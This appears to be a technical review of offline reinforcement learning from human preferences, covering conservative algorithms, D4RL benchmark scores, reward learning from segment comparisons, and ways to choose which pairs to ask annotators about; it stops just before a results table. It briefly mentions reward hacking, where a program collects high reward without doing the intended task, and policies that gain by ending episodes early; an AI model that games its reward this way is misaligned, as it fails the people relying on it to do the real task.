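# Offline reinforcement learning from human preferences, and choosing among trained policies with human feedback

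## Fixed datasets, preferences and the two points where people are asked

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. Researchers used to call it batch reinforcement learning. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again. In many settings this trial and error is too slow, expensive or dangerous. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. It would be dangerous to let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of what doctors did and what happened next.

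People can be asked for their judgement at two points. During training, they can say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, so the designer does not have to write a numerical measure of success. After training, they can help decide which of several candidate programs to deploy.

### States, actions and returns

For example, a large hospital might use a robot to deliver parcels and have logs of several thousand trips, some driven by staff with a remote control and some by an older program. At each moment the robot is in a state *s* (its position, its battery level, whether it carries a parcel) and takes an action *a* (a steering angle and a speed or, more simply, a choice between "corridor" and "loading dock"). It then reaches a new state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, a number that measures immediate success. In this example, the reward is 10 for handing over the parcel and 0 for every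 other step.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the logs, here a mixture of staff and old software. A whole trip is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a trip that delivers the parcel on its third action has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and one that delivers on its tenth has a return of about 3.9, so quicker trips have higher returns.

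The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy from then on. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest one in each state. Nobody knows them in advance, but they obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which learning algorithms exploit. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. In Q-learning, a widely used family of algorithms, a neural network estimates the Q-values, and each recorded step supplies a target for it:

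target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Training moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards this target, over and over, across the whole dataset.

### Why unfamiliar actions look too good

That maximum causes the trouble in offline learning. Suppose that every logged trip through a junction takes the corridor, which is worth 8.1, and that no trip ever cut through the loading dock. The network still outputs a value for the dock, because it outputs one for any input. Say that value is 12, even though no trip can return more than 10. The maximum is then 12, so the action that leads to the junction gets a target of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, the action before that gets 9.72, and the error spreads backwards to actions that the logs cover well. The finished policy sends the robot to the dock, where the door may be locked.

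Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. The errors can do damage even if they aren't biased upwards. If three untried actions are each worth 5 and the network estimates them at 3, 5 and 7, the estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 7. An online learner corrects such mistakes by trying the actions. When the robot drives to the dock and finds the door locked, the estimate falls. An offline learner has no such trip in its data and cannot make one, so the estimate stays uncorrected.

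Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network (the critic) to estimate Q-values and another (the actor) to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. In three experiments, they trained an offline agent on a million varied, noisy steps, on the growing experience of a second DDPG agent as it learned, and on a million steps from an expert. In every case the offline agent performed far worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The experiment with shared experience is the most informative, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data and only the one that chose the actions learned well. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert actions and its value estimates diverged.

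This problem is called distribution shift, which means that a network trains on one distribution of inputs and then has to work on another. Levine and colleagues separate its effect on actions, which corrupts training as described above, from its effect on states, which appears after deployment. A small steering error takes the robot to a spot that no logged trip visited, where further errors are more likely. They illustrate this with a network that simply imitates correct actions. If it errs at rate ε on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it could choose which states to visit and receive the correct actions there, the bound would grow only as Hε. For a trip of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

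### Two forms of pessimism

Most offline algorithms use some form of pessimism about actions that the data does not support. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) divides these algorithms into policy constraint methods, which keep the policy's actions near the recorded ones, and value regularisation methods, which alter the Q-values.

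The simplest well-known policy constraint is TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. TD3 is an online actor-critic algorithm, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, the plain imitation of recorded actions. On average over the recorded pairs (s, a), the policy maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term rewards actions with high estimated value. The second penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. Since the size of Q depends on the scale of the rewards, Fujimoto and Gu set λ to a constant α divided by the average absolute Q-value in the data, with α = 2.5. They also rescale the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but change nothing else in TD3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that TD3 has its own safeguard, since it trains two critics and uses the smaller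 of their estimates.

For example, suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, and the logged action is −0.5 with an estimated value of 8. The average absolute Q-value is also 8, so λ is about 0.31. An untried action of 0.9 has an inflated estimate of 12, so a policy that maximized Q alone would choose it. Under TD3+BC, the logged action scores 2.5 and the untried one scores 3.75 − 1.96 = 1.79, so the policy prefers the logged action. If the untried action's estimate were 15, however, it would outweigh the penalty and the policy would prefer that action.

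Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, works on the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error. In its most common version the critic minimises, on average over the dataset,

α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here α is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the α in TD3+BC. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth approximation of the largest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers the value of whichever action is currently rated highest. The subtracted mean pushes the values of recorded actions back up. If the corridor has a value of 8 and the dock 12, the bracket equals about 4.02. If training lowers the dock to 5, the bracket shrinks to about 0.05 and the penalty has little further effect.

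Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, a penalty of this kind keeps a policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value, with high probability. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single recorded action may still be too high. A harsher version without the subtracted mean bounds every Q-value separately but underestimates more. The basic proofs assume that the critic can represent any set of values exactly and that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state. The dock violates the second assumption because no trip included it, and it is the kind of action that motivated the method.

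Pessimism has a drawback under either method. Levine and colleagues point out that the behaviour policy, and every policy close to it, may be much worse than the best one the data could support. For example, a robot that stays close to the logged behaviour repeats the detours its operators took.

### The D4RL tasks and their scores

Most of the experiments in this field use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired with simulators. Three groups of tasks come up again and again:

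- Locomotion: the simulated bodies Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have to move forward. The datasets differ in who produced them. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a half-trained one and "medium-replay" data from everything seen on the way to that level, while "medium-expert" data mix half-trained and expert behaviour.
- AntMaze: a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The recorded trips often lead elsewhere, so a good policy must join parts of different trips. Mazes come in three sizes.
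- Adroit: a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The "human" datasets hold only 25 demonstrations per task. The "cloned" ones mix these with runs of a policy trained to imitate them, and the "expert" ones come from a trained policy.

The datasets differ a good deal in quality. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that a route planner generated the AntMaze trips, which therefore cover a narrow range of behaviour. It also reports that the recorded behaviour in the human and cloned pen datasets scores 70 to 90 on D4RL's scale, while the behaviour in the corresponding door and hammer datasets scores below 10.

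That scale is a normalised score:

100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A policy can exceed 100 by beating the reference expert. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy with a return of 5,000 scores 42.5. In AntMaze the reference returns are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

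In Fujimoto and Gu's tests on fifteen locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged about 65, compared with 51 for CQL and 40 for behaviour cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. However, CQL scored lower in their rerun than Kumar and colleagues had originally reported. In the original experiments, CQL was strong on AntMaze, scoring 61.2 on the medium maze with "play" data, which contains trips between hand-picked places. All five earlier methods in that comparison scored 0.

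These numbers are hard to compare across versions of the benchmark. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) write in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default offline benchmark. Its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more, so they regenerated the tasks on current software. On their version of the same maze, CQL scored 33.0, TD3+BC 59.3 and plain behaviour cloning 36.7. They warn against comparing these results with older AntMaze figures, because they used a different maze implementation and reported the best checkpoint of each run. D4RL scores are therefore best compared within a single study.

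### What people can compare

So far we have assumed that the logs contain rewards. The hospital's logs may record whether the parcel arrived but not whether the robot frightened a patient on the way. A reward formula that captures both is hard to write, and a flawed one can lead to reward hacking, in which a program collects high rewards without doing the intended task. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, review methods that replace the formula with comparisons.

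An annotator can compare two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) observe that this suits the offline setting well, because the robot has already carried out the recorded segments and the annotator only has to watch a replay. However, the annotator's judgement of a segment does not show which of its steps led to that judgement.

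A person can also compare two actions in the same state, such as heading for the corridor or the dock at a junction. The answer applies to one decision, so nobody has to work out which step deserved the credit. Zhou and colleagues consider such questions easier for people than giving exact scores or full demonstrations, but Abdelkareem and colleagues call them demanding when the aim is long-term success, because the annotator has to foresee where each action leads.

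A person can also compare whole policies, usually by watching behaviour that each one produced. These comparisons directly help in choosing which policy to deploy on the robot, but the logs contain no trips by a newly trained policy, so someone has to run it or find a way to judge it from other policies' data.

To turn comparisons into numbers, researchers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score and assumes that people choose between options with a probability that depends on the difference. For segments A and B, the score is usually the sum of the rewards along the segment:

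P(A preferred to B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Scores of 6 and 4 give 88% because the gap is wider. Under this model, disagreement between annotators implies that the two options have similar scores, though in practice it may equally come from people wanting different things.

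### Before and after training

During training, people's answers about segments or actions shape the policy. They may be used to learn a reward function for an algorithm such as CQL, or they may change the policy's training directly. Pessimism is still necessary because a learned reward for an action missing from the dataset is as much a guess as a learned Q-value.

Choosing which policy to deploy comes later and is difficult. One dataset yields many candidate policies, because algorithms, settings and stopping points vary. Fujimoto and Gu tested their policies every 5,000 training steps and found that performance still varied widely over the last ten tests for every offline algorithm they examined, including their own. Online TD3 did not vary in this way. A hospital that stopped training slightly earlier could therefore end up with a noticeably worse robot. Benchmark researchers can compare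 candidates by running them all in the simulator. A user who has only logs must either estimate performance from them (off-policy evaluation), which Fu and colleagues judged too unreliable for a benchmark, or arrange trial runs and ask people to judge them.

Labels from people are expensive, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes current offline methods as needing a substantial number of them. Many studies of "human" preferences therefore replace people with a simulated annotator, a program that makes the comparisons using a reward or value function the experimenter already has. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a common design, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the task's true rewards, multiplied by a constant that sets how consistent the answers are. If two segments have returns of 3 and 2, the program prefers the first 73% of the time with a constant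 of 1, and more than 99% of the time with a constant of 5. It can also flip a fixed share of its answers to imitate mistakes. In the benchmark study that Abdelkareem and colleagues review, two leading algorithms did well only when the simulated annotator made no errors.

Such a program is useful for comparing algorithms, since they all face the same annotator. But even its mistakes follow a rule that the experimenter chose, and its answers never reflect anything the reward leaves out. Other substitutes resemble a person even less. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, generates its preference labels automatically from fixed criteria, on the grounds that people struggle to give enough accurate ones. Zhou and colleagues label action preferences with the Q-function of a stronger policy. They trained that policy with an algorithm that continues to interact with the environment after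 its offline phase, so a hospital with only its logs could not build this annotator.

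## Learning a reward function from preferences between recorded segments

The most direct way to use people's comparisons is to learn a reward function from them and then run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm with that reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) calls this procedure offline preference-based reward learning, or OPRL. Shin and colleagues first proposed it in 2021 under the name OPAL.

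### The two stages

The first three steps below produce a reward function, and the last two produce a policy:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and form pairs of them.
2. Show pairs to an annotator and store the answers. OPRL starts with a few random pairs (five in a simple maze, 50 for a running robot) and then picks further pairs that it expects to be informative.
3. Train a network that gives each recorded state a reward, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts the annotator's answers.
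4. Use the network to write a reward on every transition in the whole dataset, including the many that no annotator saw.
5. Run any offline algorithm on the result. Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

In step 3, the network minimises the logistic loss, which for a single comparison is

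loss = −log P(preferred segment beats the other) = log(1 + exp(score of the other − score of the preferred segment))

For example, take three segments from the hospital robot's logs, each three steps long. In A, the robot takes two corridor steps and hands over a parcel. In B, it takes one corridor step, passes very close to a patient and hands over a parcel. In C, it takes two corridor steps and then waits. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reward function holds one number for each kind of step, and every number starts at 0.

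The annotator prefers A to B. Both segments score 0, so the model gives A a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one comparison the rule is

change in a step's reward = learning rate × (1 − P) × (its count in the preferred segment − its count in the other)

With a learning rate of 1, the corridor step gains 0.5 and the close pass loses 0.5. The handover stays at 0 because it occurs once in each segment. The annotator then prefers A to C, and this second answer raises the handover and lowers waiting:

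| Kind of step | Count in A | Count in B | Count in C | Reward after "A beats B" | Reward after "A beats C" too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Handover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

After the first update, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the model gives A a 73% probability of being preferred. If the same pair came up again, the push would be 0.27 instead of 0.5. The pushes shrink as the predicted probability of the preferred option rises, and they reverse only if an answer favors the other option.

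A real reward network computes rewards from the state's features instead of storing a separate number for each kind of step, so changing the reward of one step also changes the rewards of similar steps. This lets a few answers label a million transitions. However, the network's predictions can be wrong for states unlike those in the labelled segments, and the offline algorithm trains the policy as if these predictions were correct.

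### Behaviour that no recording showed in full

Because the reward comes from people and not from the logs, the logs can serve a purpose they weren't recorded for. In one test by Shin and colleagues, the dataset showed a small simulated robot moving between random points in an open room. One of the authors compared pairs of segments, favouring counter-clockwise movement. No segment contained a complete circuit, but the trained policy circled the room repeatedly because the offline algorithm joined pieces of different trips that each covered part of the circuit. In another test, the supervisor wanted the robot to avoid one region of a maze. With 25 comparisons beyond the initial ones, the trained policy took the longer way round to its goal.

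They measured the effect in CartPole, a simulation of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The dataset had 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, all under random control. In these runs, the pole was near upright with the cart in view for an average of 23 steps. A policy trained on preferences for balancing raised this to 111. Training on preferences for clockwise spinning increased the time spent spinning that way from 71 steps to 128, and training for counter-clockwise spinning increased it from 72 to 190.

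Balancing for 111 steps is still only a little over half of a 200-step run. Shin and colleagues compare the policy with the random data but not with a policy trained on a hand-written balancing reward, so the shortfall may come from a flawed learned reward, poor data or the offline algorithm. They also attribute the CartPole preferences to a "supervisor" without saying whether that was a person.

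In their pilot study, six people each compared 100 random pairs to teach a goal location in Medium-Maze, where a simulated ball has to reach a fixed target. The researchers could not retrain the reward networks quickly enough between questions, so they collected all the answers first and then trained each reward function on 15 of them. With 15 answers picked from the pool of 600, the policy recovered most of the benefit of the true reward, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for a reward of zero everywhere.

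The pilot is less informative about how to pick the answers or whose to use. Fifteen answers drawn at random from the pool gave a score of 122.5, practically the same as the 122.6 result. Reward functions trained on one participant's answers, chosen by the same rule as in the 122.6 result, scored between 114 and 122 and averaged 117.25. The participants were all teaching the same target, so pooling their answers did not mix conflicting aims. All six also taught the counter-clockwise orbit, but Shin and colleagues judged those results by how the paths looked and give no score.

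### One answer for many steps

In the worked example, the update rule singled out the bad step in B because B's other steps also occurred in A. Suppose B's first step had gone past a lift instead of along the corridor. The same answer would then lower the rewards for passing the lift and passing the patient by 0.5 each, even though the annotator had no objection to the lift. A later comparison could correct this, but with few labels there may not be one. In the human data that several of the studies below share, each locomotion segment is 100 steps long, so a single answer covers 200 steps.

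Chance makes the problem worse. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a gamble. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The safe action is better on average. Their example dataset contains four comparisons:

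- a lucky gamble beats the safe action (twice)
- a lucky gamble beats an unlucky one
- the safe action beats an unlucky gamble.

If every reward starts at 0, applying the update rule to these four answers raises the risky action's reward by 0.5 and lowers the safe one's by 0.5. The answers are all correct, but three of the five gambles in the comparisons ended well, whereas in reality only one in ten does. Gao and colleagues trained the standard reward function 500 times on this dataset. It predicted every answer correctly in all of the runs, but rated the risky action above the safe one in almost half of them. A reward function can therefore predict the annotator's answers accurately and still assign credit to the wrong steps.

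This need not ruin the policy. The offline algorithm adds up rewards over time, so the low reward in the bad state also counts against the gamble. But the algorithm has to make up for a misleading reward on the first step.

### Learning which steps mattered

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question two assumptions behind the standard score: that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. People watch a segment as a short film, so an early event can colour their view of a later one, and a single dramatic moment can decide their answer. The Preference Transformer therefore scores a segment as a weighted sum:

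score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Here H is the number of steps. The reward r at each step depends on the segment up to that point, while the weight w depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1. A transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, computes both. It learns them from the same comparisons, using the same logistic loss, so nobody has to mark the important moments.

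The weights change how credit is divided among the steps. If the three steps of segment B have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, training pushes the reward for the close pass eight times as strongly as the reward for either neighbouring step. After training, though, the method discards the weights and labels the dataset with the rewards alone. In one maze, Kim and colleagues found that the weights spiked when the four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

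The researchers labelled the preferences themselves, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers per task. In the medium AntMaze tasks, 100 answers took at most ten minutes. In the large ones, 1,000 answers took one to two hours. They trained the policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns values only from recorded actions, so it never has to estimate the value of an unfamiliar one. Across four AntMaze datasets, the average score was 59 with the true reward, 49 with the Preference Transformer and 20 with the standard reward network. Across four locomotion datasets, the scores were 84, 84 and 62, in the same order. On robot-arm tasks, the success rates were closer, at 79%, 75% and 73%.

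They also taught the one-legged Hopper to do double backflips with 300 human answers, which the standard network failed to do. This task suits the method particularly well because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, which can't be determined from its current position.

Later results make the transformer's advantage look less general. When Gao and colleagues reran the standard network on the same human labels, it scored 64 on one Hopper dataset, where Kim and colleagues had reported 12. One difference was that Gao and colleagues forced all rewards in these tasks to be at least zero. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that expects negative rewards can gain by falling early. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two networks on a much larger set of human labels. With IQL, the standard network averaged 73 on locomotion and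 the transformer 69, and both scored 56 on AntMaze. The transformer did better in the hand-manipulation tasks and when the offline algorithm was CQL or TD3+BC. Some of Kim and colleagues' gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### Judging a step by its likely future

Gao and colleagues approach the credit problem differently with Hindsight Preference Learning, which lets the reward for a step depend on what happens next. During training, the reward function takes as input the state, the action and a compressed summary of the following few steps (five by default). It can then learn to give the gamble a higher reward when it ends well than when it ends badly.

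But an offline algorithm needs a single reward for each state and action. A second network therefore learns from the unlabelled logs which futures usually follow each action. The method samples 20 of these futures and averages their rewards. If the gamble's reward is 1 when it ends well and −1 when it ends badly, the average is close to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, while the safe action gets about 0. In the experiment with repeated training runs, this method consistently rated the safe action higher.

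The odds now come from the large unlabelled dataset instead of the few compared segments, where lucky gambles were overrepresented. But they are still the odds under the behaviour policy. If the hospital's operators usually braked too late after entering a ward, entering a ward gets a low reward, even for a new policy that would brake in time.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Kim and colleagues' human labels and on further human labels for the simulated hand. On the four locomotion datasets it averaged 90, compared with 81 for their own version of the Preference Transformer and 78 for the standard network. On the pen-twirling task with human demonstrations, it scored 71, compared with 11 and 14. But Yuan and colleagues used the same pen dataset and offline algorithm with different human labels, and got 57 from a standard network and 66 from a transformer. Much of the large gap in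 Gao and colleagues' pen results is therefore probably due to the labels or the implementation. The method's advantage is more credible when the labelled segments and the unlabelled logs come from different behaviour policies, which is the situation it was designed for. Gao and colleagues constructed several such mismatches, and the method beat the alternatives in most of them.

### Doing without a reward network

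*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ignores the credit problem and does not train a reward network. It gives every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment a reward of −1, then runs an offline algorithm on the labelled segments.

They prove that these labels minimize the logistic loss if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of state and action occurs twice in the dataset. The loss falls as the gap between the two segments' scores grows, and each step's reward can be set independently, so the best fit assigns +1 to every step of the winner and −1 to every step of the loser.

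This only means that the labels fit the answers as closely as possible. In the experiments the segments were 20 steps long, so the gap between winner and loser was 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 40 makes the preference nearly certain, even when the annotator found the two segments almost equal. The proof also leaves out the assumption a network adds, that similar steps deserve similar rewards.

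When a step occurs several times, its labels are averaged. In our example, after "A beats B", the corridor step has two labels of +1 and one of −1, for an average of 0.33. The close pass averages −1 and the handover 0. The first update of the reward network put the steps in the same order. With many overlapping segments, averaging simple labels can therefore be enough to separate good steps from bad ones.

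Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine locomotion datasets, using only a simulated annotator. It averaged 65, compared with 56 for a learned reward network and 85 for the true reward, but results varied widely between datasets. Binary labels matched the true reward's score of 98 on the Hopper dataset that mixes half-trained and expert behaviour, but scored 29 to the true reward's 94 on the Hopper dataset with varied training data. They also did worse than the reward network on two of the three "medium" datasets. The high scores may be due more to the data than to the labels, because Shin and colleagues found that on several locomotion datasets even a constant reward works about as well as the true one.

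Another practical drawback is that the method trains the policy only on segments that someone has compared, whereas OPRL could use 15 answers to train on a whole dataset. A hospital with thousands of trips and a few hundred answers would have to leave most of its logs unused.

### Adding machine-made labels

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also addresses scarce labels, by generating more. It starts with 100 labelled pairs per task, from a dataset that has 2,000. It uses these pairs to train three reward networks, and it also trains a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Running the current policy in the transition model produces simulated segments. The reward networks compare these segments in pairs, and their predicted preferences become new labels.

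Many of the artificial labels will be wrong, so LEASE keeps one only if the three networks' average probability exceeds a threshold, typically 0.85, and their probabilities are close. Probabilities of 90%, 88% and 92% that a segment is preferred pass both tests. Probabilities of 99%, 95% and 65% still average 86%, but their standard deviation is about 0.15, well above the limit of 0.05 or 0.08, so LEASE discards the label. It then trains the reward networks once more on the real labels and the artificial ones it kept.

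Liu and colleagues derive a bound that shows the trade-off. With high probability, the reward model's expected loss is at most its training loss plus a term for the complexity of the network and two further terms:

ηΩ + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2N))

Here η is the share of artificial labels that are wrong, Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair, N is the total number of labels, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05 and Ω = 3, raising N from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the second term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 5% of the artificial labels are wrong, the first term adds 0.15, so the bound still improves. If 13% are wrong, the first term adds 0.39, which outweighs the reduction in the second term.

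On six locomotion datasets labeled by people, the offline algorithm CQL had an average score of 59.4 with 100 labels alone. LEASE raised this to 64.4, about the same as the 64.5 with 2,000 labels. But about two thirds of the improvement came from one Walker2d dataset, where the score varied by 18 points between runs. With IQL, LEASE raised the average only from 65.2 to 66.7, compared with 77.9 for 2,000 labels. On the simulated hand, where a program provided the labels, LEASE came close to the 2,000-label result with CQL and slightly exceeded it with IQL.

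The artificial labels contain no new human judgement. They can help a network apply 100 human answers more consistently, but they can't add preferences that those answers didn't cover. LEASE scored 63.6 on the locomotion tasks with only 20 labels, so either it needs very little human feedback or these tasks don't require a very accurate reward function.

### Human and simulated answers

Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of a simulated annotator that always picks the segment with the higher total reward. The two often disagreed in every group of tasks. In AntMaze, a person can see that a robot is heading the right way, but the simulated annotator cannot, because the maze gives a reward only on arrival. On some easy tasks, such as locomotion, the standard reward network did better with the simulated answers than with the human ones. A method tested only on simulated answers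 may therefore look better than it would with people. This caveat applies most to binary reward labelling, which Xu and colleagues tested without any human answers.

Yuan and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with about 100 paid crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received a task description, criteria for judging and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also checked workers' labels against a small set of expert answers and discarded those that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

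They then trained policies on the true reward, on simulated answers and on the crowd's answers, with both kinds of reward network. The average D4RL scores were:

| Offline algorithm and tasks | True reward | Standard network, simulated | Standard network, crowd | Transformer, simulated | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| IQL, AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
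| IQL, Adroit | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL, locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| CQL, Adroit | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3+BC, locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| TD3+BC, AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| TD3+BC, Adroit | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with simulated ones, which is true for IQL. Crowd labels gave slightly lower scores in all six IQL comparisons, but never by more than about four points. For the other two algorithms, the result depends on the reward network. With a transformer, crowd labels always gave higher scores than simulated ones. With the standard network they usually gave lower scores, and TD3+BC scored 23 points lower with them on locomotion. Each figure is based on only three training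 runs per dataset, so the smaller differences mean little.

The choice of offline algorithm often mattered more than the source of the answers. On one Hopper dataset with the standard network, CQL scored about 2 with rewards learned from either kind of answer, compared with 95 with the true reward. On the Adroit tasks, CQL did far better with learned rewards than with the true one. A problem with how CQL handled the scale of the original rewards is a more likely explanation than special insight among the annotators.

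These scores also favour the simulated annotator, because a D4RL score measures the benchmark's own reward and the simulated annotator answers from that same reward. If people care about something else, such as a natural gait, a policy that respects their wishes may score lower. In practice, the researchers limited how far the human answers could depart from the benchmark. Gao and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues' annotators had written criteria for Hopper, which told them to prefer the robot that gets further while using little energy but to mark down unstable landings. The crowd workers had similar instructions, and the filter removed those who disagreed with the experts. The labels are therefore much better evidence of how well people can apply a stated goal than of what they would have wanted without one.

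Outside D4RL, the crowd's answers compared more favourably with simulated ones. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from the crowd for each of five Atari video games, and policies trained on them scored higher than those trained on simulated answers in all five. Three of the differences were tiny. The clearest was in Breakout, where the crowd's answers led to a score of 33.5 and simulated answers to 3.0, though the true reward gave 79.9. For three simulated driving tasks, the researchers wrote a reward with eight components as a benchmark. Policies trained on it succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for simulated answers based on that reward and 71% for the crowd's answers. The crowd's answers did better than the hand-written reward in left turns across traffic, with a success rate of 70% compared with 53%, but worse in the other two tasks.

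## Choosing which segments to ask about

Even modest logs contain far more pairs of segments than anyone could judge. If the hospital cuts its robot's trips into 10,000 segments, they form about 50 million pairs, and the annotator may have time to judge 50. Random pairs would waste some of that time, because many would show two uneventful stretches of corridor or an obvious choice, such as one between a delivery and a collision. Several methods therefore score many candidate pairs by how useful an answer would be, ask about the best one, retrain on the answer and repeat.

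### Disagreement and information gain

The two standard scores rely on an ensemble, a group of reward networks trained on the same answers from different random starting weights. Shin and colleagues used seven. The networks make similar predictions where the answers so far determine the reward, and differ elsewhere. An alternative that takes less computation, called dropout, runs a single network many times (30 in their experiments) and switches off a random part of its last layer each time.

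The simpler score measures disagreement among the networks. If a fraction p of them predicts that the annotator will prefer segment A to segment B, the pair scores p(1 − p). The score is 0 when the predictions are unanimous and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly.

Expected information gain also depends on how confident each prediction is:

information gain = H(average of the predicted probabilities) − average of H(each predicted probability)

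H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Here H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty. The formula takes the ensemble's overall uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which network was right.

For example, four networks might make these predictions for four pairs from the hospital's logs:

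| Pair of segments | Predicted chance that the annotator prefers the one named first | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trip close to a patient, slow trip at a distance | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Two almost identical corridor runs | 55%, 55%, 45%, 45% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Short trip that blocks a door, longer trip that doesn't | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
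| Delivery, collision | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by disagreement puts the identical corridor runs above the blocked door, because the networks split evenly over which run is better. Ranking by information gain scores the corridor runs near zero, because every network predicts a probability close to 50%, so the answer would hardly favour one network over another.

### How the rules compared

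Shin and colleagues tested both scores, with ensembles and with dropout, on five tasks where a policy needs an informative reward to do well. A simulated annotator always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. In their results, 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 that of a random policy:

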